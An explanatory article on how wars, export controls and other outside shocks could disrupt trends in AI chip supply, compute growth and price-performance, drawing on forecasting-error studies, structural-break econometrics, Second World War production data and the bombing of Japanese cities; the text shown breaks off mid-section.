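# How Wars, Embargoes, Pandemics and Energy Crises Could Break AI Compute and Hardware Trends

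## Which AI hardware trends do forecasters extend, and what counts as an outside shock?

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are well suited to the matrix multiplication in neural networks. Models trained with more compute have consistently performed better, so people forecasting AI capabilities often start by estimating how much compute will be available.

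Forecasters usually measure how fast compute has grown and extend that rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind each leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, instead projects a slowdown. Annual growth falls from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the world has too few of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. AI computing capacity still reaches roughly 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. The limits in that forecast are industrial, whereas wars, embargoes, pandemics and energy crises are outside shocks. They can close a factory or a shipping lane within days, and a curve fitted to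 past sales does not predict them.

### Four series that are easy to confuse

Forecasters extend four different series, and a shock would hit each of them differently.

The flow is the computing power sold in a given period. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the quarterly flow has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s.

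The stock is all the computing power in use, which rises as new chips are added and falls as old ones are retired. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimated that it had grown 2.6 times in a year as of November 2026. Li's main subject was agentic inference capacity, meaning how much work the installed chips can do when they run AI agents. That grew 4.6 times, on an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic. Estimates of growth in compute therefore depend partly on what the chips are used for.

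A disruption affects chip sales faster than it affects the total stock of chips. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year and few chips are retired, about 60% of the stock is less than a year old. After a year without sales, existing chips would still be running, but the stock would be at 40% of its trend level.

Price-performance is how much computing a chip delivers per dollar, and estimates of its growth differ. Epoch AI averages over the chips bought each quarter and finds a gain of 49% a year since 2023 in constant dollars, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period but only one maker, with 102 Nvidia data centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years while release prices rose almost 15% a year, which gives about 41% more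 computing per dollar each year. Earlier Epoch work on some 170 devices from many makers put the gain at 30% a year. Over five years, gains of 30%, 41% and 49% compound to factors of 3.7, 5.6 and 7.3, so the choice of measure alone can change a forecast by a factor of about two, even without an outside shock.

The flow of computing power sold equals dollars spent times price-performance, the computing power each dollar buys. According to Epoch's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $22 billion in early 2024 to about $60 billion in late 2025, or roughly 1.75 times a year. So about half of the growth in the flow came from buyers spending more. A shock can cut the flow either by making chips more expensive or by leaving buyers with less money to spend.

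The last series is the compute used to train the largest models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, twice the flow's current rate of 2.5. Longer training explains slightly less than half of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that developers have lengthened their biggest runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which would raise 2.5 only to 3.5. Much of the rest arises because the training figure includes years before 2024, when chip supply grew faster than it does now. An older Epoch AI estimate, from January 2026, had total chip capacity growing by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Multiplied by 1.4, that gives 4.6, close to the observed five. But runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and the largest should reach that length around 2027. With total capacity now growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, fivefold growth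 could then continue only if each record run used a larger share of the world's chips. Growth in training compute may well slow even without an outside shock.

### From design to power

All four series depend on one supply chain, whose output can grow only as fast as its slowest step. The first step is chip design. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia had designed about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. China's Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

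To make advanced AI chips, factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns smaller than a virus. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces about 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced processes in volume production. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are in Taiwan, so a conflict there is a major concern for the supply of AI chips.

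The chip then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC, which also makes processors, joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into data centres, and a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also calculated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Data centres also need electricity. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and all AI data centres together had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

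The damage from a shock to one step of chip production depends on how much slack that step has, which changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the bottleneck from packaging, in late 2024 and early 2025, to memory, where Epoch expects it to stay through 2027. In 2025 the four big American chip designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its leading-edge processor output. If a modest share of processor output disappeared, AI firms could outbid phone makers for what remained. A similar loss of high-bandwidth memory would fall almost entirely on AI chips, because hardly anyone else buys it.

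Factories make the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. A factory stoppage would therefore show up in sales figures about four months later, and a packaging stoppage about two months later.

### Dip, level shift, slope change

A shock is an abrupt event that moves a series away from its trend. It is exogenous if its cause lies outside the series. An earthquake under a chip factory is exogenous to chip sales, because chip sales do not cause earthquakes.

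Shocks can affect a trend in different ways. After a dip, the industry makes up the loss and the series returns to its old trend line. After a level shift, growth resumes at the old rate, but the series stays below the old line. A slope change permanently alters the growth rate.

Suppose yearly chip sales stand at 100 and the trend is growth of 2.5 times a year. In year 1 something happens, and sales grow only 1.5 times.

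| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 | 3,906 |
| Dip | 100 | 150 | 625 | 1,563 | 3,906 |
| Level shift | 100 | 150 | 375 | 938 | 2,344 |
| Slope change | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |

By year 4, sales in the dip scenario are back on the old trend. The level shift keeps sales at 60% of the old trend permanently, which means they reach each level on that trend less than seven months late. The slope change has delayed sales by about 27 months by year 4, and the delay grows by almost seven months each year after that. For a forecast reaching five or ten years ahead, whether growth resumes at the old rate matters far more than the depth of the first drop.

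The rows are identical in year 1, though, which is when people most want to know which one they are in. The stock of chips is even less informative. In this example it ends year 1 at 76% of its trend, because it still includes the chips sold in earlier years.

AI hardware data are noisy because progress arrives in product generations. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled over the following year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The slow stretch was a gap between generations, though anyone fitting a line in mid-2024 had good reason to conclude that the slope had changed. Nvidia's last three main data-centre designs came out in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so a slow year between them is normal.

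Juniewicz and You found some signs that the flow has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may be another lull, because Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. The effect of a shock during such a lull is very hard to separate from the lull itself, and an analyst who attributes the whole shortfall to the shock will probably overstate the damage.

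### Shocks that AI helps to cause

The earthquake is clearly an outside shock. Export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad, are harder to classify. They look like an outside event to a chip company that loses a market, but the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 because those chips had become central to a contest over AI. It would have had much less reason to do so if AI compute had been growing slowly and mattered little. Statisticians call such a cause endogenous, meaning that it comes partly from the series itself.

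The controls are also tied to the trend because they apply to chips above set performance levels, so ordinary progress brings new chips under them. When Del Sozzo and colleagues applied the 2022 and 2025 versions to their 102 Nvidia chips, neither covered any chip released before 2019, but at least one covered most chips from 2020 onward. Nvidia responded to the controls by designing variants for the Chinese market that stayed within the 2022 limits, and the government revised the rules in 2023 to cover those too.

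The growth of global AI compute helps explain why US export controls exist, but it is little help in predicting when they will next change or in which direction. Washington tightened the controls in 2023, extended them in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year, and compute grew fast throughout. For a forecaster, the timing of these changes is therefore close to exogenous.

Other events fall between the two cases. AI demand was a major cause of the memory shortage that began in 2025, so forecasters should treat the shortage as a limit on the trend rather than an outside shock. An earthquake or a naval blockade may have nothing to do with AI, but the harm to AI compute would depend on how heavily the industry relies on a few plants, and the AI boom has increased some of that reliance.

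A forecaster can treat earthquakes as equally likely whether AI compute grows 1.5-fold or fourfold a year. New export controls are more likely if compute grows faster, because the chips then matter more to governments. Assigning the same chance of new controls to every growth path would therefore understate the risk to the fast ones.

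## How far off are trend forecasts normally, and do their errors already include shocks?

Trend forecasts miss even in years without shocks, and a shock stands out only if it pushes the outcome beyond the usual error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured that error for 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They used hindcasts, meaning they forecast a technology's later costs using only its costs up to a past date, then compared the forecast with what happened.

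Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied went through structural breaks, points where the trend itself changed. They did not model these breaks, but argued that the measured forecast errors already include their effect. If so, a forecaster who uses those errors has allowed for wars and embargoes without treating them separately.

### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with the natural logarithm of cost, because steady percentage improvement then becomes a straight line. A change of 0.10 in logs is roughly 10%, and a change of 0.69 is a factor of two. Their model is a random walk with drift:

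y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the log of cost in year t, and μ is the drift, the average change per year. The last term, n(t), is that year's surprise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. The drift is negative for costs and positive for price-performance, but the rest of the mathematics is the same. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so every surprise permanently shifts the level.

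To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. This average equals the latest value minus the value m years earlier, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out.

The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New surprises pile up over the τ years, with a total variance of τK². The estimated drift is also somewhat off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ. Adding the two gives

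expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a miss. In multiples of K, it grows as follows.

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, misjudging the slope is the larger source of error. In a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, it accounts for four-fifths of the expected squared error. Short records also make K uncertain. With five yearly changes, that uncertainty doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated noise, and with 15 it adds about 17%.

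Many AI series are this short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the number of frontier models up to 2028 using data from 2017 to 2023, which often provide only six points for setting its 90% intervals.

### What the hindcasts found

For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes, so that even short series would yield many forecasts. They moved the starting date through every series, which produced 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. They then divided each error by how much that technology's yearly changes had recently varied, so they could pool errors from technologies as different as polyester and transistors.

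The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. But the squared errors were roughly twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond put this down to correlated noise: a bad year tends to precede another bad year. They replaced the independent surprise with

n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

where v(t) is a fresh surprise and θ is the share of last year's surprise that carries over. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones across the whole range of horizons. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a handy approximation for long series and horizons, which is to multiply the squared error by (1+θ)²/(1+θ²). At 0.63 that comes to 1.9.

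Some of this correlation may arise because many of the series are yearly averages. A price jump in October barely moves that year's average and shows up mostly in the next year's.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 for θ because it matched the forecast errors they observed. When they estimated θ directly from the series, they got about 0.25, which a statistical test rejected as too low to explain the errors. So 0.63 also reflects whatever else made the forecasts miss, which may well include structural breaks. This supports their claim that the errors include past breaks, but it also means that nobody can say how much of the error the breaks account for. In 2017, Lafond and colleagues went back to values of about 0.2 for their own solar forecasts.

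Farmer and Lafond have better evidence that breaks in a trend do not ruin forecasts. When they lengthened the fitting window from 4 years to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as the model predicts. If slopes had changed often, adding older data would at some point have made the forecasts worse.

### Does a surprise last?

Earlier work on technology trends mostly used a different model, in which the series scatters around a fixed line:

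y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The surprise e(t) affects only its own year. If the line is known, a forecast 20 years ahead is as accurate as one for next year.

Suppose price-performance normally gains 0.35 a year in logs and a war leaves it 0.70 below its expected level in a single year. On the random walk, every later year is also expected to be 0.70 lower than it would have been. This is a level shift, with price-performance staying at half its old trend level, or two years of normal progress behind. On the fixed line, price-performance is expected to return to the old trend the following year, so the war leaves only a dip. With correlated noise and θ at 0.63, the expected loss grows to 1.14 in the second year, a lag of more than three years. The war-year data are the same in all three cases, so whether the damage is forecast to be permanent depends on the choice of model, which forecasters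 usually make long before any war.

The slope cannot change in either model, because both hold μ constant. A forecaster who refits the random walk after the war may still estimate a lower slope. With five yearly changes in the record, the 0.70 loss lowers the estimated drift by 0.70/5, or 0.14 a year. A new five-year forecast then ends 1.40 below the old trend. Half of that shortfall is the loss itself, and the other half comes from the lower drift estimate, which is an artefact of the short record.

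Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier fitted fixed lines to much the same data, including the cost of residential solar power, which had recently risen because materials had become more expensive. The model assumed an immediate return to the line, so it forecast a cost for the next year far below the latest observed one. Solar panels did become much cheaper over the next few years, so the fixed line was right about the direction in that case.

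The price-performance of AI chips similarly improved slowly before Nvidia's Blackwell generation, then largely caught up within a year, as a fixed trend line would suggest. One episode is weak evidence, though, and Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series too short for the standard tests that distinguish the two models.

Forecasters seldom use the random walk. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, lists growth curves in 28 of the 72 articles it covers and some form of random walk in at most four.

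### A few large breaks can pass for a random walk

Economists had the same dispute about national income. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long-run series for the American economy and concluded that 13 behaved like random walks, which would mean that every recession had a permanent effect. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that a few unusual events had distorted the test results.

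Perron's argument is clearest for a series that closely follows a straight line, except that the line drops once and never recovers. The usual test allows for only one unbroken line, so it treats the drop as a large surprise that lasted and cannot reject the hypothesis that all surprises last. Perron proved that no amount of data fixes this.

He then devised tests that allow for one break. When he allowed for a sudden drop in level at the 1929 crash, he could reject the random walk for 11 of the 14 series. For American output after the Second World War, he placed the break at the 1973 oil price shock, when the growth rate fell. In his account, those two events were the only shocks with persistent effects.

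Perron had to assume that the shocks of 1929 and 1973 came from outside the ordinary process, and he chose the dates knowing what had happened. *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, by Zivot and Andrews, criticizes this and instead estimates the break date from the data, which makes the test stricter. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) compares the results. Of the 13 series left after excluding the one that had never looked like a random walk, Perron rejected the random walk for 10, Zivot and Andrews for 3, and a later test allowing two breaks for 5. Byrne and Perman add that a trend with several breaks is hard to tell apart from a random walk, which is in effect a trend that breaks a little every year.

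Statistical tests may never show which view is right for a series as short as AI compute. If the random walk is right, a war is a large draw from the same distribution as every other surprise, so forecasters can learn something about it from past noise. If Perron is right, frequent small surprises fade and rare large ones last, so noise measured over ordinary years contains almost no information about the next war. An error band built from that noise will be too narrow for a decade with a major war, and wider than necessary for a quiet one.

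### How far the historical errors can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond concluded that structural breaks happen but are too small and too rare to make technology costs unpredictable. The hindcasts support this for the technologies and years in the study, but those technologies and years may not resemble AI compute during a war over Taiwan or a long energy crisis.

Of the 53 series, 27 cover 15 years or fewer, and only one, for milk, runs longer than 40. Together they hold about 1,000 years of data, but a world war or an oil crisis hits every technology in the same calendar years, so 50 overlapping series may contain one such event or none. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those records, for products made largely from oil and gas, stop just before the oil shock that Perron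 singled out.

The selection also favours technologies that did well. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose about 0.13 a year. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they applied the test to each full series, and a forecaster in the middle of a series would not have known which technologies were about to stall. Nagy and colleagues, who assembled most of the data, accepted only series of at least ten years with no missing years, so an embargo that halted production for two years could have disqualified a technology.

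Farmer and Lafond found that removing a random half of the technologies made little difference, but that check cannot correct for kinds of technology missing from the dataset. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the dataset probably has a strong sample bias. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, including Farmer (2024), list data selection bias among the faults that make technology forecasts unreliable.

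The most serious gap in the historical errors is lost capacity. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their database, so they could not separate two explanations of progress. On a learning curve, also known as Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of the total number of units ever made. On a simple time trend, cost falls as time passes, however much is produced. The two give nearly the same forecast when production grows steadily, as it almost always did in this data. If a blockade cut chip output by half, a learning curve would predict slower progress in price-performance and a time trend would predict no change. The historical errors include almost no cases that could show which is right. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because wars have sometimes raised output and, with it, the pace of learning.

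Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails, meaning extreme surprises more frequent than a bell curve allows, but their pooled errors contain two weak hints of rare events. At one and two years ahead, the errors were visibly larger than predicted, though still within the range of chance. In their simulations, heavy tails raised errors mostly at short horizons like these. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, which is what occasional setbacks would produce. Neither hint deserves much weight, because the first could be chance and the second rests on much less data.

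### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose price-performance improves by 0.35 a year, or 42%, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's chips. Let the yearly noise K be 0.15, as Farmer and Lafond found for solar panels, and let the record contain 15 yearly changes. A five-year forecast then has a standard error of

0.15 × √(5 + 25/15) ≈ 0.39

which is a factor of about 1.5. The central forecast is a gain of 5.8 times, and one standard error either way gives a range from 3.9 to 8.5.

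A shock that sets price-performance back by two years lowers it by 0.70, or 1.8 standard errors. Ordinary variation would produce a shortfall at least that large about 5% of the time, so the setback falls just outside a 90% interval.

The answer depends heavily on the noise. With θ at 0.63, the standard error rises to 0.51, so a two-year setback is only 1.4 standard errors, and the chance of a shortfall that large is about 9%. K matters even more. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, and their fit across technologies implies a K of about 0.29 for a drift of 0.35. Laser diodes, which improved by 0.36 a year, had a K of exactly 0.29. With that K and no correlation, the standard error is 0.75, and a two-year setback is less than one standard error.

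A wide band like this covers the size of the setback but is not a reliable guide to its probability. The 5% reflects how often bad luck occurred in the historical record. A forecaster who thinks the next five years are more dangerous than the years in that record has to add the extra risk separately.

All of this concerns cost, but the flow of AI compute is a quantity, and Farmer and Lafond suspected that production strays from an exponential path more than cost does. They cited wind power, whose growth changed abruptly around 1988. Memory chip output was steadier. Lafond and colleagues estimated that it grew 0.63 a year with noise of 0.25, compared with noise of 0.38 for cost.

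Applying that 0.25 to AI chips gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the flow, which is currently growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.92 in logs. That growth rate rests on about two and a half years of data. Epoch AI's quarterly figures help in estimating the noise but hardly improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. With m at 2.5, the standard error of a five-year forecast is about 0.97 in logs, a factor of 2.6. A shock that wiped out a year of growth would shift the outcome by about one standard error, and an analyst looking back from 2031 could easily mistake it for a poor estimate of the drift.

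## What did wars do to the cost and performance of technologies?

Under Wright's law, a technology's cost depends on how much of it has been made, while a simple time trend ties cost only to the date. The two are hard to tell apart when output grows steadily, so wars can help by disrupting that growth. Between 1940 and 1945, American weapons output rose enormously and then fell, for reasons that had little to do with what the weapons cost. Economists have used those years to measure how much extra production lowers costs. They have also used the bombing of Japan to measure how well places recover from destruction.

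### Wright's law

Wright's law takes its name from the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who reported the pattern in aeroplane costs in 1936. Later studies found the same pattern in ships, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors. In symbols, Wright's law is

c = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₀ is a constant, and Z is cumulative output (all the units made so far), which economists also call experience. If the exponent b is 0.33, each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−0.33), or 0.80, a 20% fall. Wright's aircraft came close to that figure, and What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives the same figure for solar panels.

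Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used an equation that combines this with a time trend, on which cost falls at a steady rate a:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

When output grows at a steady rate, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so peacetime data rarely show whether costs fall with time or with cumulative output. For AI chips, sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year and price-performance about 49% a year. Those figures fit a pure time trend as well as they fit a learning curve on which each doubling of cumulative sales cuts the cost of computing power by 26%.

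Falling costs can also raise output, because cheaper products sell more. Suppose a product's cost and price fall 10% a year for reasons unrelated to output. Demand grows 10% a year regardless of price and another 1% for each 1% fall in price, so output grows 20% a year. A chart of cost against cumulative output would then show cost falling 29% with each doubling (an exponent of 0.5), even though the added production caused none of the fall. The economist William Nordhaus published the general form of this argument in 2014.

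### American war production

War orders largely avoid both problems. The United States made roughly two thirds of the equipment produced by the two sides, and its defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940 officials used twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had cut these to three, all concerned with speed and the use of available factories. A War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Because demand depended on events on the battlefield, output also rose and fell rather than following a steady trend.

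Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked that September at about 400 a month. It had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to the peak, but the labour hours needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout. On logarithmic scales, a plot of hours per car against cumulative output is close to a straight line, as Wright's law predicts. If cost had depended on the current rate of production, it should have risen when output dropped.

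Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The most detailed contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft at particular plants, 23 for Ford products and five for ships. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken mainly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches. Each estimate below measures the effect of one cause while holding the other constant.

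| Data | Average monthly fall | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. This is an average of rather different results, and the effect of experience also varied widely between products. The estimates from price indices are the least secure. When each branch has its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the margin of error is wide. The researchers also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before the war, and other plausible assumptions raise the share due to time to at most about 70%.

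Labour hours fell much faster than cost, partly because aircraft dominate the labour data and partly because labour is only one component of cost. For Boeing's B-17 bomber, labour hours per airframe fell by about 85% between September 1941 and December 1944. The price the government paid fell by only about 40%, from $242,200 for the first mass-produced model to $144,824 for the last.

In the labour series, the time trend alone would cut hours by about 23% a year, far more than ordinary peacetime progress could explain. The trend probably includes effects of the war itself, such as new machinery and a surge of military research. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for each product, so they could not separate out the effect of research. Forecasters should therefore not assume that half of the wartime gain would have happened without the war.

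Most of these products also kept a fixed design so that factories could make them in volume. Boeing froze the basic B-17 design after building 134 of an eventual 6,981. AI chips improve largely through new designs, so the wartime exponents may not reliably predict how fast chip costs would fall.

### What did the factories learn from?

Studies of individual industries dispute whether cumulative output was the real cause of falling costs. The most detailed case against it is the B-17. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* (1999) examined Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle. Each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941, when the plant delivered its first mass-produced B-17s, and 15,316 hours by August 1944. The plant then cut production, and by December 1944 the figure had risen about 39%, to 21,357 hours. Wright's law cannot explain that rise, because it ties labour hours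 to cumulative output, which never falls.

The usual account of learning by doing, in which workers get better with practice, also fits the plant badly. Many of its skilled craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with inexperienced recruits who often did not stay long. The plant gained little equipment during its steepest improvement, since 96% of its wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942. Its tools and layout suited 75 aircraft a month, but it delivered 362 at its peak in March 1944.

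Mishina attributed the improvement to how managers organised the work. The building had run out of floor space, so output could rise only if each aircraft spent less time inside. Managers split the work into smaller subassemblies, tightened the flow of parts and cut the time workers spent correcting pieces that did not fit. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

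He then compared three measures of experience: elapsed time, cumulative output, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached. Record monthly output fitted the data best, and once it was in the equation, cumulative output explained nothing more. This suggests that a plant learns when it has to exceed its previous best. The current production rate has a separate effect on labour hours. In his fitted equation, cutting monthly output to a third raises labour hours per aircraft by about a third, and restoring output reverses the increase.

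Mishina acknowledges that the B-17 cutback coincided with the plant's conversion to the larger B-29, and that this disruption may have hidden some learning. Lafond and colleagues found that his result did not hold across their larger dataset, and the M-20 is a counterexample. Still, the B-17 plant shows that a cut in output can raise unit costs even when the factory is undamaged.

As American yards mass-produced Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, they needed fewer labour hours to build each one. An influential 1965 study attributed this to learning, but the economist Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the gain came from additional capital. This matters for shocks because bombing a yard can destroy its equipment, and with it the gains that came from capital, without erasing the yard's past production experience.

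Knowledge gained from production can also fade. Another study of the Liberty ships estimated that only about 3% of the yards' accumulated knowledge remained after a year. That figure is hard to believe, and Mishina doubts that anyone can explain such rapid forgetting. But *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000), which analysed costs at a commercial aircraft maker, also found that the value of past production depreciated over time. When Lafond and colleagues added depreciation to their equations, the share due to time rose somewhat but the fit barely improved.

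The most serious statistical objection is that the military tended to give orders to the plants most likely to deliver quickly, as Ilzetzki (2023) points out in *Learning by Necessity*. Good plants would then accumulate more output because they were improving, which makes learning look stronger than it was. Ilzetzki used data on 61 aircraft plants making 83 models. To isolate demand that did not depend on a plant's own performance, he counted the aircraft of the same broad type made at all other plants. A change in strategy from fighters to bombers, for instance, would raise orders at bomber plants whether or not they were efficient.

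With this method, each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. This productivity measure covers capital as well as labour and adjusts for how intensively plants used their equipment. Plants close to full capacity at the start of the war gained 60% to 100% more in the following year than less busy ones. They outsourced more work, and Ilzetzki found suggestive evidence that they were more likely to replace near-handmade methods with production lines. Those with large wartime output also patented more in the decade after the war.

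Ilzetzki's result is the best evidence that war demand caused at least part of the improvement, because it directly addresses how orders were allocated. It also helps explain how American industry exceeded expectations. In 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, and leading economists calculated that the country lacked the capacity. Industry built roughly twice that number in 1944 alone. However, the plants Ilzetzki studied could add shifts, hire workers and subcontract to other firms. Chip factories that lack lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory have fewer options.

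### Computing before and after 1945

Extra wartime orders made existing products cheaper. Computing changed more, as electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, revised the series using the cost and speed of machines from adding machines to modern computers. The revised series gives a logarithmic rate of 45% a year since 1945, which compounds to about 57%, so the two estimates agree. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the prewar rate of around 3% a year for 60 years would have predicted a sixfold gain. At the 45% logarithmic rate, the gain was several hundred billion-fold.

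In the terms used for shocks to AI compute, this is a very large slope change. A statistical test put the most likely year of the break at 1944, but the data could not firmly distinguish it from neighbouring years. Data from before 1945 are crude. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 early technologies he collected, and estimates for some machines differed by a factor of three. Errors of that size could change the estimated date of the break or the early growth rate, but they could not account for the later gain.

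Nordhaus dated the break but did not test whether the war caused it. The timing and the wartime demand for calculations of artillery trajectories and nuclear weapons suggest a connection. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was finished just after the war. But engineers were already working on the main components when the war began. The relay machines in Nordhaus's data date from 1939, and vacuum tubes were by then well established in radio equipment.

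Wartime orders also cannot explain why rapid progress continued for six decades after the war, through transistors and then microprocessors. The war may instead have brought forward a change that would have come anyway. If it did so by five years, at a logarithmic rate of 45% a year, computing was about nine times cheaper at every later date than it would otherwise have been. That is a level shift, although it looks like part of a slope change on the chart. The war would have caused the new growth rate only if electronic computing would never have developed without it, which seems unlikely. The number of years saved is a guess, because there is no record of the same technology developing without a war.

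Even so, the episode shows how extending a trend can fail. Wartime spending went into replacing mechanical calculators as well as making more of them, and the resulting gains were far larger than the calculators' learning curve could have predicted. A future war might likewise push money into new kinds of AI hardware, but a single case cannot show how likely that is.

### When bombing destroyed the capacity

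The American factories were not bombed, so their records don't show the effects of losing capacity. Japan's cities lost capacity on an extraordinary scale. American strategic bombing targeted 66 of them, most heavily in the last five months of the war. Davis and Weinstein asked in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) whether the bombing permanently changed the cities' relative sizes.

Davis and Weinstein measured 303 cities' shares of the national population. If shares follow a random walk, as technology costs do in Farmer and Lafond's model, a bombed city stays small, and its loss does not predict its later growth. If a city's underlying advantages determine its size, it should regain its lost share. Most tests of this kind struggle because researchers must infer the shocks from the series itself. Davis and Weinstein had records of deaths and destroyed buildings, so they could estimate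 how much of each city's decline came from the bombing.

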